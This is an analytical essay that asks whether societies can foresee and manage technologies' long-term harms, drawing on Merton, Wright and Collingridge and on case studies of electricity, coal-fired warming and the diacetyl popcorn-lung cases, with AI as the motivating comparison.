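# Can people foresee and manage the long-term consequences of the technologies they create?

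## The argument and how past cases can test it

New technologies have effects their makers don't intend. Some of these effects are harmful, and the harm can take decades to appear. Lead additives stopped car engines from knocking but also spread poison through the air. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that worked well in spray cans, damaged the ozone layer. Sociologists, historians and regulators have studied such cases for most of a century, asking whether anyone could have foreseen the harm and why it took so long to correct. These questions now have practical importance because artificial intelligence is spreading.

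A recurring pessimistic argument is that people are good at inventing things that solve immediate problems, but poor at foreseeing or managing what those things do decades later. One version draws on four examples (electricity, artificial flavours, pesticides and plastics) and extends the lesson to AI. Published versions use different examples. The physicist Mark Buchanan, in the Guardian's *Why does technology create new problems for each one it solves?* (2025), discusses overfishing, non-stick pans and plastics before turning to the race between AI companies. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) opens with leaded petrol and goes on to asbestos, DDT and thalidomide. Information Matters' *Is AI the New Plastic?* (2025) compares AI only with plastic, arguing that both offer immediate benefits that blind people to wider risks.

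### The argument in steps

Put as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who develop a technology aim at benefits that are near and visible.
2. The harms are often slow and diffuse, and often fall on people other than those who profit.
3. So people find the harms late, and correct them later still.
4. AI is a technology like the rest.
5. So people will find the harms of AI late, and correct them later still.

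Premise 1 is fairly safe. Buchanan's Guardian article borrows an explanation of it from the anthropologist Sander van der Leeuw. People solve a problem by building a simplified model of the part of the world that bears on it, then acting on the model. The solution often works, but it also affects things the model left out, and the surprises come from those effects. IEP Bocconi's *Is Technology our Enemy?*, an essay on inventions that "bite back", makes the related point that many inventions work before anyone understands why. One example is the Haber-Bosch process of 1912, which makes ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. By 2000 the process lay behind about 40 percent of the protein in the world's crops. No one suspected until long after its invention that nitrates from farmland would feed algal blooms and leave dead zones in coastal waters.

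The best source for premise 2 is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which collects case studies of fourteen well-known hazards. The agency writes in the preface that preventing a harm usually costs identifiable people money now, while the losses from doing nothing are vaguer and come later, and it is less clear who will bear them. Chemicals pose a further difficulty, according to the Consilience Project, because their effects build up slowly and resemble those of other diseases, and because when nearly everyone has been exposed, researchers have few unexposed people for comparison.

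The argument is weak at step 3, which does not follow from premises 1 and 2. A chemist can predict a harm decades before it occurs, and a government can act on the prediction. To conclude that slow, scattered harms will be discovered late and corrected even later, the argument must also assume that people fail to predict such harms, fail to act on the predictions, or both. The usual version of the argument does not specify which.

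### Foresight and management

Foresight means identifying a consequence, and roughly its size and timing, early enough to act on it. Management means preventing, limiting or repairing a harm once someone has identified it. The Consilience Project combines the two when it traces today's problems to effects that people "either did not predict or did not mitigate sufficiently in advance", but the two failures call for different responses. If people cannot foresee harms, warnings about a new technology are of little use, and the sensible response is better testing and a margin for surprise. If people foresee harms and carry on anyway, more research will not help much, because the problem lies in who bears the harm, who profits and who has the authority to stop them.

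Plenty of evidence shows that people can fail to manage a technology's harms even when they know about them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the tobacco companies, which learned from internal research that cigarettes caused cancer but kept selling them and funded campaigns of denial for decades. The European Environment Agency dates the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896 and the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, even "loud and late" warnings had no effect in some of the agency's cases.

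These dates show only that somebody had thought of the harm by then. An early warning is the first documented and reasoned statement by a competent person that a technology may cause a particular harm. It is not yet foresight, because competent people warn about many things, and in hindsight people pick out the warnings that were right. An official who read the asbestos warning in 1898 did not know that it would turn out to be one of these. Whether society could have known about the harm, with enough confidence about its scale to justify acting, has to be judged separately, from what people knew at the time.

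### Merton's five causes

In a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of why actions have effects that nobody expected. He wrote about deliberate action in general, which includes inventing, and named five causes of such effects.

Ignorance is the obvious cause of unforeseen consequences. Merton thought more study could not always remove it, because time and effort are scarce, people have to act before they know everything, and some outcomes depend on chance. Error means holding a wrong view, typically that what worked before will work again in changed circumstances. Another cause is what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which someone wants the intended result so badly that they do not consider what else might follow. Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound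 to act regardless of the consequences. Merton's example, from Max Weber, was the Protestant ethic, which led believers to work hard and live frugally out of duty, and the wealth they accumulated eroded their frugality.

The fifth cause is the self-defeating prediction. A public forecast becomes part of the situation and can change the outcome. Merton thought Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer had this effect, because it helped spur the labour movement, which then slowed the trend.

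Of Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences, ignorance and error are failures of foresight. Immediate interest and basic values are harder to classify, because a person who refuses to consider the consequences could perhaps have foreseen them. Self-defeating predictions make the historical record difficult to score, because a warning that people heed in time looks wrong afterwards. Merton also cautioned against taking "unanticipated" to mean "undesirable". A list of disasters leaves out the unanticipated consequences that were good.

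### Progress traps

The argument's best-known phrase, "progress trap," comes from the writer Ronald Wright's 2004 lectures, *A Short History of Progress*. *Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?* (Wright, 2019) defines it as a chain of successes that leads to disaster once it reaches a certain scale. Stone Age hunters improved their methods until they were killing game faster than it could breed. The Sumerians, in what is now Iraq, irrigated their fields in a way that eventually made the soil salty. Books from Scotland's *A Short History of Progress* gives the example of mammoth hunters, for whom learning to kill two mammoths instead of one was progress, but learning to drive 200 over a cliff was too much progress.

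Wright adds the problem of scale to Merton's argument. Killing a second mammoth did no damage, so it gave hunters no warning about killing 200. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen et al., 2023) describes a similar process in four stages: an innovation, growing dependence on it, a period in which the signs of trouble stay hidden, and entrapment. In the paper's antibiotics example, medicine and other systems came to rely on the drugs, people took them for granted, and poor monitoring delayed the response as resistance spread between countries.

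Progress traps are seriously limited as evidence for the pessimistic argument because Wright began with fallen civilisations and worked backwards to their successes. This method will always find traps, but it cannot show how many chains of success ended well. Wright's claim that people seldom see the dangers before it is too late is also in tension with his complaint that short-term thinking now draws people into problems that science can "not only observe but foresee". If he is right about the older cases, they were failures of foresight, whereas climate change, as he describes it, is a failure of management.

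### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the two failures as a single dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In the central passage, quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), he argues that people can control a technology while it is young, but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". The dilemma has an information half, which concerns foresight, and a power half, which concerns management.

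The power half of the argument rests on entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and interests around a technology that makes it hard to change. The political theorist Langdon Winner made the same observation in 1980, in a passage that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes. He wrote that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and less as equipment, money and social habit build up around it. Ramapo College's *Behavioral Progress Traps* (2011) gives the example of electricity. A century ago a city could have managed for a month without it, because people still had other ways of doing things, which they have since got rid of.

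According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge found further obstacles. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options people consider. Experts with a stake in a technology deflect criticism of it. Mistaken decisions are slow to correct in large projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure; his examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. The law is also slow to respond, because courts tend to react to obvious wrongs and legislators often want evidence of harm before they act, as Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

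A worked example shows how the two halves combine. Suppose that use of a product doubles every nine years, that its harm becomes visible after 20 years, and that a law to control it takes another 15. After *t* years, use is 2^(*t*/9) times its starting level. Use has therefore grown to 4.7 times its starting level when the harm becomes visible at year 20, and to 14.8 times when control begins at year 35.

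The fifteenfold growth is the product of a 4.7-fold increase before anyone sees the harm and a further 3.2-fold increase while people who know about it argue over a law. With perfect foresight and the same slow legislature, control would begin at 3.2 times the starting level, and with no foresight and a legislature that acted at once, it would begin at 4.7 times. Either improvement alone would help a great deal but would not stop the growth. These figures understate the effect of the delay in lawmaking when a substance does not break down. Because output keeps rising, nearly three-quarters of everything made in the 35 years is made after the harm is visible.

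The numbers are invented, and real growth rarely keeps doubling at regular intervals. Fifteen times the use also does not mean fifteen times the difficulty. If a cheap substitute exists, a firm can switch quickly even when its product is widely used.

That points to a weakness in the dilemma as a general law. It describes two pressures but not how strong they are in a given case. The claim that people know too little early on to justify control also depends on how much knowledge counts as enough, which is partly a choice. Someone who favours precaution, which means acting against a possible harm before there is proof of it, will decide much earlier that they know enough. Critics also say that the dilemma divides a technology's life too neatly into early and late, when there is a long middle period in which people know something and can still change something. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically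 Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He favoured technologies that are easy to correct.

### What to ask of each case

A fair test requires asking the same questions about every case. The European Environment Agency asked its authors, all specialists in the hazards they covered, when the early warnings came, what people did about them, and what costs and benefits followed. This report extends that method with six questions.

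1. *What did the developers intend?* A side effect of a product that works is a different matter from a product that fails.
2. *Who warned of the harm, and when?* What matters is the content of the warning as well as its date. "This may be dangerous" is worth less than a mechanism and a rough scale.
3. *What did nobody yet know?* This guards against hindsight, and separates ignorance from neglect.
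4. *What did people do?* Firms, scientists and courts can act as well as governments.
5. *How long did it take?* The response lag is the number of years between the early warning and the first measure that substantially reduced the harm.
6. *What would have happened without the technology?*

People often skip the last question, though the answer can change the verdict. The *Weekly Progress Roundup* from Human Progress, a site that campaigns for a more favourable view of progress, points out that modern pesticides replaced compounds of lead and arsenic. About a teaspoonful of one of these, Paris Green, could kill a person. The newer chemicals can still do harm, but that harm has to be compared with the harm from what farmers would otherwise have sprayed.

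The choice of cases matters as much as the questions. The European Environment Agency chose well-known hazards, so its collection is full of missed alarms, where people warned of a real harm but action did not come in time. These cases can show how such failures happen, but estimating how often they happen also requires technologies that turned out well, harms that people prevented, and false alarms, where authorities regulated a feared harm that later proved not to exist. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a broadly pessimistic 2026 forum post, concedes that vaccines and modern sanitation have done good from the start. On the optimistic side, IEP Bocconi publishes the claim that fixing one technology with another has worked "more often than not", but gives no tally. Counting successes is also difficult because some technologies that now look safe may have harms that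 nobody has found.

Given cases of both sorts, the claim that people cannot foresee a technology's long-term consequences gains support if serious harms arrived without any competent warning before the technology was in wide use. It loses support if people repeatedly predicted the mechanism and rough scale of the harm, or if forecasts of technology prove accurate when checked. The claim that people cannot manage the consequences depends on how long they took to act after a warning. Long delays after clear warnings would support it, while prompt action, or delays that shorten from one generation to the next, would count against it. A record of early warnings followed by long delays would weaken the first claim and strengthen the second.

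Premise 4 needs separate evidence. Statisticians call the past cases used as a guide to a new one its reference class, and the choice of class can determine the conclusion. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* acknowledges that its sample of technological revolutions is very small, and raises the question of whether the arrival of a new and smarter species might be a better comparison. Long lags in the past are a reason to expect long lags with AI only if their causes, such as slow harms, scattered victims or heavy investment, are also present with AI.

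## Electricity and the warming caused by the fuel burned to make it

Electricity kills people directly through shocks and fires. It also does harm indirectly, because most of it has come from burning coal and gas, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. People acted on the direct dangers much sooner. Insurers and engineers had agreed on national wiring rules for the United States by 1897, fifteen years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York. A Swedish chemist calculated in 1896 how far extra carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, but emissions from American power stations did not peak until about 2007.

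### Shocks and fires

The dangers of electricity were clear almost immediately. By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 electrical fires in 65 New England textile mills. Shortly after Edison's Pearl Street Station opened in 1882, an accident there nearly killed a worker, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *The National Electrical Code (NEC) and the National Electrical Safety Code (NESC)* (2016). By 1888 the United States had more than 200 central power stations but essentially no agreed standards for delivering current to customers.

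Overhead wires caused the greatest alarm. A history of New York from CUNY, the city's public university, describes how the wires multiplied and their voltage rose after 1880, when the first station for arc lamps (very bright street lights) opened there. *Deaths from Electricity*, a report in the Auckland Star in February 1890, gives a list from official American records of 116 people killed by lighting wires in nine years. Seventy-two died between 1880 and 1887 and 44 in the next two years, so the yearly toll roughly doubled. Experts put the true total at 200. *The Electrician*, a trade paper, wrote that the deaths had been much exaggerated and that interested parties were deliberately spreading alarm.

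There were grounds to suspect Edison's motives, because he had invested heavily in direct current, which flows one way. His rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses many times a second and which a transformer can step up to high voltage to send cheaply over long distances. Edison reportedly electrocuted animals with alternating current to persuade legislators that direct current was safer. In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison*, written in November 1889, Brown, an engineer who campaigned on the same side, said that alternating current had killed 40 people, 11 of them in the previous three months. He also hoped that New York would adopt its health department's proposal to limit alternating current to 260 volts.

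Brown was right that high-voltage wires strung carelessly over a street kill people, but his remedy, a 260-volt limit, was wrong because it would have eliminated the main advantage of alternating current, which today's grids use safely. An official in 1889 could not have worked out which part of the warning was sound by asking who had an interest in it, because everyone who understood the subject had one.

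A single death prompted more action than the statistics had. On 11 October 1889, a lineman working on what should have been low-voltage telegraph wires in lower Manhattan touched one that was in contact, some blocks away, with a high-voltage line. He died above a lunchtime crowd. In *Letter from Joseph Ignatius Constantine Clarke*, a newspaperman who saw the death asked Edison for "a strong word from a strong man". Three days later, Manhattan had what Jonnes (2004), in *New York City's First Blackout*, calls the nation's first blackout. Once the withdrawal of a court injunction freed the city to act, officials cut down miles of dangerous wire, even though this left streets dark.

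The more lasting correction came from fire insurers, who paid for the losses. They had serious doubts about the electrical exhibits at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, so a young engineer named William Merrill inspected them and made the necessary wiring changes. The fair lit about 160,000 bulbs and had no major electrical fire. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, Merrill then opened a testing laboratory with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. The laboratory ran its first test on 24 March 1894 and later became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods.

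By 1896 at least five sets of installation rules were in use, and they often conflicted. Delegates from the electrical, insurance and architectural trades met to write a single set, which the National Board of Fire Underwriters published in 1897 as the *National Electrical Code*. This response came about sixteen years after the fires of 1881. The code covered wiring on the customer's side, so people who worked on the lines had to wait until 1915 for a matching code for generation, transmission and distribution.

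Electrocutions in the United States later fell from an average of 1,101 a year in the 1970s to 246 a year from 2011 to 2022, according to NEMA (2022), the trade association of electrical manufacturers. Allowing for population growth, the annual rate fell from about five deaths per million people to fewer than one. NEMA attributes much of the fall to devices that cut the current when it leaks to earth, which the code first required in bathrooms in 1975. Government statistics in Ault's *1995 National Estimates of Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* also show a fall, from 810 deaths in 1985 to 560 in 1995. However, NEMA's figure of 41 deaths a year from consumer products looks too low. The federal safety regulator, CPSC, counted 100 in 2019 and 90 in 2020, and its *Electrocutions 2011 to 2020* found that the death rate from such products had been rising over the decade.

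People reduced the dangers of electric shock and fire fairly quickly, for reasons that did not apply to carbon dioxide. Shocks and fires are immediate and visible, and an investigator can usually trace them to a particular wire. Insurers lost money on every fire and could refuse cover to anyone who ignored the rules. Nobody had to give up electricity, and better insulation and inspection cost little compared with its value, so the industry had good reason to cooperate.

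### Arrhenius and Callendar

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages. He suspected that changes in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air had caused them, because the gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground gives off. It was difficult to work out how much a given change would affect the temperature, and *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) reconstructs how he did it.

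No laboratory could yet directly measure how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb at the right temperature, so Arrhenius used an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the full moon. The moon's surface is about as warm as the Earth's and gives off similar rays. When the moon is low in the sky, its rays pass through more air, and therefore more of both gases, before they reach the instrument. Arrhenius compared measurements taken with the moon at different heights to work out how much heat each additional quantity of gas absorbed. He then split most of the globe into blocks of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude and calculated the temperature change in each, season by season. Finally, he corrected for warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. The work took about a year and at least 10,000 calculations.

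The result, in Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), was a rule that climate scientists still use. Each time carbon dioxide is multiplied by the same factor, the temperature rises by about the same amount:

warming = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *C*/*C*₀ is the new concentration divided by the old one, and *S* is the warming from a doubling. Arrhenius, calculating by hand from measurements of moonlight, put *S* at 5 to 6°C, so a 50% increase in carbon dioxide would bring a little over 3°C of warming. The history magazine Distillations gives the range from current models as roughly 3 to 5°C, which is close to his estimate.

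Arrhenius's estimate of the timing was much worse. His colleague Arvid Högbom had calculated that a year's coal burning raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (1896 to the present, updated 2026), Arrhenius thought a doubling would take perhaps 3,000 years at the 1896 rate of burning. Without the oceans, his estimate would have been 500 years, but he expected seawater to absorb five-sixths of the added gas. (Crawford reverses the two figures, so that the oceans speed up the rise, which cannot be right.) A doubling is now possible by the late 21st century, about 200 years after he wrote.

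Most of that error can come from the assumption that people would go on burning coal at the same rate. If emissions grow by 2 percent a year instead, and everything else in Arrhenius's estimate stays the same, the time *T* to a doubling satisfies (1.02^*T* − 1)/0.02 = 3,000, which gives about 208 years. Arrhenius noticed the growth himself, and by 1908 he thought the warming might appear within a few centuries.

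He also thought the warming would be pleasant. In his 1896 lecture he looked forward to descendants living "under a warmer sky", and in his popular 1908 book he promised better climates and larger harvests, especially in cold countries. Another scientist, Walther Nernst, daydreamed about setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the planet.

Most experts soon stopped believing in the effect. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström reported that removing a third of the carbon dioxide from a tube scarcely changed the heat that passed through it. He concluded that the carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed nearly all the heat it could. His measurement was slightly off, and his reasoning was wrong because the Earth loses heat to space from the thin, dry upper layers of the atmosphere, where more carbon dioxide does make a difference. Arrhenius made a similar argument in reply, but hardly anyone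 noticed. As late as 1951 a standard American reference work on meteorology described the carbon dioxide theory as abandoned.

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the idea that carbon dioxide from burning fuel warms the climate in 1938. He averaged temperature records from 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3°C in fifty years, which agrees well with modern reconstructions (Climate Lab Book, 2013). He estimated in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (Callendar, 1938) that people had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air over that period and that three-quarters of it had stayed there. He estimated that this gas had caused 0.003°C of warming a year, about half of what he had measured.

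Callendar repeated both of Arrhenius's mistakes. He assumed constant emissions in his projections, as Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) point out in *The Sky is Rising!*, and he expected the warming to help northern farmers and hold off the return of the glaciers. Later work also suggests that most of the warming he had found was natural. His critics therefore had good reason to doubt him, even though he was right about the mechanism.

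Arrhenius, in 1896, and later Callendar predicted that burning coal would warm the climate, and they estimated the warming per doubling of carbon dioxide quite well. But they badly misjudged how fast it would happen, and they expected it to be beneficial and did not foresee the damage. Even a government that believed them completely would have had no reason to burn less coal. An early warning has to identify a harm, so dating the warning about climate change to 1896 makes the world's response look slower than it was.

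### What American utilities knew

Scientists began to describe the warming as a danger in the 1950s. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, warned an oil-industry symposium about it in 1959 (Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz, *Utilities Knew*, 2017). Earlier predictions had underestimated how fast carbon dioxide would build up in the air, but a 1965 White House report overestimated it, predicting a 25 percent rise by 2000 when the actual rise was about 15 percent.

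The electricity industry heard the warnings directly. In June 1968 Donald Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, told the annual convention of the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, that the build-up of carbon dioxide might trigger catastrophic changes in climate, though the scientific basis for prediction was "still very weak". The head of the Atomic Energy Commission raised the problem at the 1969 convention. In 1971 Carroll Wilson, a management professor at MIT, spoke there about melting sea ice and rising oceans, and said that nuclear power was the only alternative then available if the world had to stop burning fossil fuels.

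The industry responded by funding a little research. In its plan for the years to 2000, it set aside $1.5 million to study the long-term effects of power plants, including carbon dioxide, which was less than one dollar in 20,000 of a programme averaging $1.1 billion a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities set up in 1972, later did more serious work. Cyril Comar, one of its senior officials, told Congress in 1977 that if the warming proved a major concern, burning fossil fuel would be "essentially unacceptable". John Laurmann, a researcher the institute had funded, wrote in 1978 that the evidence suggested starting at once on a fifty-year move away from carbon. Meanwhile, utilities were building coal plants in response to the energy crisis, and in 1976 American Electric Power took out a newspaper advertisement calling for more coal.

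Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz's account of the 1970s needs some caution because they work for a watchdog that campaigns against the utilities' climate record, and they had little access to private discussions before 1988. Another reason for caution is that an internal memo from 1977 listed models whose forecasts of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 0.7 to 9.6°C. An executive who read it could honestly have decided to wait for better science, but hardly to commit to decades of new coal plants in the meantime.

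The utilities' later conduct is harder to excuse. *The American electric utility industry's role in promoting climate denial* (2022), a peer-reviewed study by Emily Williams, Leah Stokes and colleagues, covers the industry's public and internal messages. It draws on 188 documents dating from 1968 to 2019, according to Meyer's *It Wasn’t Just Oil Companies Spreading Climate Denial*. In the 1970s the utilities treated warming mostly as a scientific question. By the late 1980s executives were arguing that they could not solve it alone. They were right about that, since American power stations produced about 7 percent of global emissions. But as the science became firmer, industry groups began to deny it. The Edison Electric Institute helped to found the Global Climate Coalition, which fought limits on emissions, and backed a 1991 advertising campaign that mocked the idea of warming. The two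 main industry bodies did not consistently accept both the science and the need for policy until 2015. Neither disputed the findings when Meyer asked.

American power-station emissions peaked about 42 years after the 1965 report, and even that peak is a weak measure of success, since emissions in 2016 were still above their 1989 level. Part of the delay fits the Collingridge dilemma, because utilities had sunk billions of dollars into plants that they did not want to close. But the industry also spent money to make the knowledge look weaker than it was, which is not part of the dilemma. Parson draws a similar distinction in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Smog and ozone loss became political issues soon after scientists identified their causes, whereas scientists had known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and interested parties manufactured most of the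 later controversy.

### Is coal to blame, or electricity?

One can object that electricity itself did not cause this warming. Dams and reactors can generate electricity without burning coal, and factories, trains and stoves burned coal long before power stations did. Arrhenius and Högbom counted the coal that industry burned in the 1890s, when only a small part of it was used to generate electricity.

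The objection is right about causes, and it weakens electricity as an example of an invention with hidden consequences. The warming came from an old fuel whose effect on the air scientists had already described. But the objection does not excuse the utilities, which chose the fuel and kept choosing coal after speakers at their own conventions had named an alternative. Electricity also made it easier for people to use coal without noticing, because the smoke came out of a chimney miles from the person who switched on the light.

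Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal plants caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010. He attributes this 44 percent fall to tighter controls. Even the lower figure is about three times his estimate of all past and future deaths from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The victims of coal smoke are scattered, and no doctor can trace a particular death to a particular plant, so in that respect the harm is more like warming than electrocution. But it builds up over years rather than centuries, its mechanism was familiar, and utilities could reduce it with filters and scrubbers while keeping their plants running. Regulators acted late but removed a good part of the harm.

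Fine particles from burning fuel reflect sunlight, and they probably hid some of the warming between the 1940s and the 1970s. When rich countries cleaned up their air, they also made the warming from carbon dioxide easier to see.

If the fuel is the problem, people can fix it without giving up electricity, by replacing fossil-fuel power stations and keeping the power lines. This is happening slowly. Electricity generation still produces close to two-fifths of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide, but low-carbon sources supplied about 41 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the think tank Ember, and solar and wind power are increasing that share.

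A fair account also compares electricity with what people would have used otherwise. New York's arc lamps replaced dim and dirty gaslight, and even at the height of the panic over wires, the *New York Evening Post* saw no reason to think the city would return to gas permanently. Open flames and smoky fuels are still dangerous where people lack better choices. The World Health Organization attributes around three million deaths a year to smoke from cooking with wood, dung, charcoal, coal and kerosene. Electricity is only one way to replace those fires, and coal power has also killed many people, but if people had refused electricity in 1882, they would still have been exposed to smoke from other fuels.

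### The slow arrival of the benefits

People misjudged the benefits of electricity as well. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why American factories gained so little from electric motors for so long. In 1899, nearly two decades after Pearl Street opened, motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came during the 1920s.

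According to David, factory owners first used electricity to do the same job as steam. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The main gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required redesigning the factory, and it seldom paid to tear down one that was still profitable.

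This suggests that inventors can overlook the benefits of their work as well as the harms. In 1882, lighting was the near and visible benefit of electricity. The rearranged factory floor was neither near nor visible, and it took about as long to arrive as many of the harms on the pessimist's list. Factory owners delayed because their existing plant was too valuable to scrap, and utilities later kept burning coal for the same reason.

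## Artificial flavours and how their safety was judged

Flavour chemists began by finding a cheaper way to make something people already wanted. Vanilla comes from the pods of an orchid that most growers have to pollinate by hand, and in the nineteenth century it was a luxury. In 1874 two German chemists, Ferdinand Tiemann and Wilhelm Haarmann, worked out how to make vanillin, the compound that gives vanilla most of its taste, from a substance in the sap of conifers. Haarmann opened a factory to make it for sale. Other firms later made vanillin from clove oil, paper-mill waste and petrochemicals, and its price fell sharply. The molecule is identical to the one in the pod, and after a century and a half nobody has found that it does serious harm in the amounts people eat.

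Flavourings also replace taste lost in processing. Heating, canning and drying drive off many of the compounds that give food its taste, so a manufacturer who wants food to keep for months often has to put some back. By the 1950s Americans were eating a good many added chemicals, and Congress decided that somebody should check new ones before they went on sale. Nobody had a comparable duty when Edison opened his Pearl Street power station. Flavours therefore show how well people foresee harm when the law requires them to look for it.

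### The law of 1958

Under the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, a company that wants to use a new additive must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe, and wait for approval. Congress exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe in their intended use, known as GRAS substances. People originally took the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), a history of the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight.

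But companies can decide for themselves that experts agree a substance is safe, and they need not tell the FDA. The agency proposed a voluntary notice system in 1997 and finalized it in 2016. By March 2025 it had filed more than 1,200 notices. Holland & Knight also report that by 2011 at least 1,000 substances had entered American food without a notice or public disclosure of safety data.

The flavour industry has a more open version of this arrangement. Since 1960 a panel of scientists convened by its trade association has judged which flavourings are generally recognised as safe, and it publishes the list. The panel members know the chemistry, and people eat most flavourings in tiny amounts, but the association represents the firms that sell the products. Thomas Neltner and colleagues reviewed 451 of the voluntary notices in 2013 and found the same problem. In every case the people vouching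 for the substance were the manufacturer's employees, employees of a consulting firm it had picked, or a panel chosen by the manufacturer or the consulting firm.

The same law contains the Delaney clause, which forbids the FDA to approve any additive that causes cancer when people or animals eat it, whatever the dose. Under this law, a company could declare its own flavouring safe without telling anyone, but the FDA could not approve an additive that gave rats tumours, even if the agency thought it posed no risk to people.

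### Diacetyl and the popcorn workers

Diacetyl is a buttery-smelling compound that manufacturers used to flavour microwave popcorn. The FDA still regards it as safe to eat. In May 2000 a doctor told Missouri's health department that eight former workers at the same popcorn factory appeared to have bronchiolitis obliterans, a rare, irreversible disease in which scarring blocks the smallest airways. Four of the eight were waiting for lung transplants.

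The state's investigators grouped the factory's former workers by how close they had worked to the heated tank of oil and flavouring. CDC's *Fixed Obstructive Lung Disease in Workers at a Microwave Popcorn Factory*, a 2002 report from the federal public health agency, records illness in four of about 13 former mixers, four of about 276 people who had packed the popcorn nearby, and none of about 136 who had worked farther away.

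One patient was a 40-year-old woman who had never smoked and regularly walked three to five miles a day. She started on the packing line in October 1993. By the following June she could blow out only 30 percent of the normal amount of air in one second. An allergist had diagnosed bronchitis, hay fever and asthma. Her cough did not ease when she was away from work, so there was little reason to suspect the factory.

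Kreiss, Gomaa and colleagues then examined the people who still worked there (*Clinical Bronchiolitis Obliterans in Workers at a Microwave-Popcorn Plant*, 2002). Of about 135 employees, 117 answered a questionnaire and 116 took a breathing test. Based on a national health survey, and adjusting for age and smoking, the researchers expected about six people to have obstructed airways, but found 21. Among those who had never smoked, they expected one and found 13.

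To see whether the flavouring was responsible, Kreiss and colleagues measured diacetyl in the air of each work area and multiplied the level by the time each person had spent there. They divided the workers into four equal groups by total exposure. In the two groups with the lowest exposure, 10.3 percent had obstructed airways, compared with 24.1 percent in the next group and 27.6 percent in the most exposed. Five of the six quality-control workers, who popped sample bags all day, were affected.

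The survey was taken at one moment, in November 2000, when the air may have differed from the air that did the damage. That air also held more than 100 volatile compounds, so diacetyl might only have been a marker for the actual cause. The survey probably understated the harm as well, because the sickest workers had already left. Animal experiments have since strengthened the case against diacetyl. Rats that breathed the butter flavouring suffered airway damage, and *The Burden of Respiratory Abnormalities Among Workers* summarises later experiments in which diacetyl itself caused severe injury.

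There had been earlier cases of the disease. In 1985 a bakery supplier in Indiana asked the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace hazards, to investigate two cases of severe lung disease among workers in its mixing room. Both men were non-smokers, aged 28 and 30, and the second had taken over the first man's job. McConnell and Hartle (1986), in *International Bakers Services, Inc*, concluded that something in the room had probably made them ill, but could not identify it. They checked the dust for bacterial toxins and for enzymes that break down protein. They also reviewed the chemicals in use, including about 200 FDA-approved flavour ingredients, and found none that had been linked to the disease.

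This was an early but vague warning. It justified controlling dust in that room, as McConnell and Hartle recommended, but not singling out butter flavouring. *Not Just an Aroma Compound*, a 2026 review, says the first evidence that diacetyl could poison people appeared in 1979, but that little was known about inhaling it before the Missouri cases. The FDA judged flavourings by the amounts people eat, as CDC pointed out, and did not consider workers breathing high concentrations for months, so an ingredient could pass every test the food law required and still be dangerous to the workers who handled it.

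Once investigators suspected the flavouring, the factory acted quickly. CDC recommended respirators and better ventilation, and by spring 2002 new controls had cut exposure by several orders of magnitude. This was within two years of the doctor's report, but about 16 years after the Indiana report.

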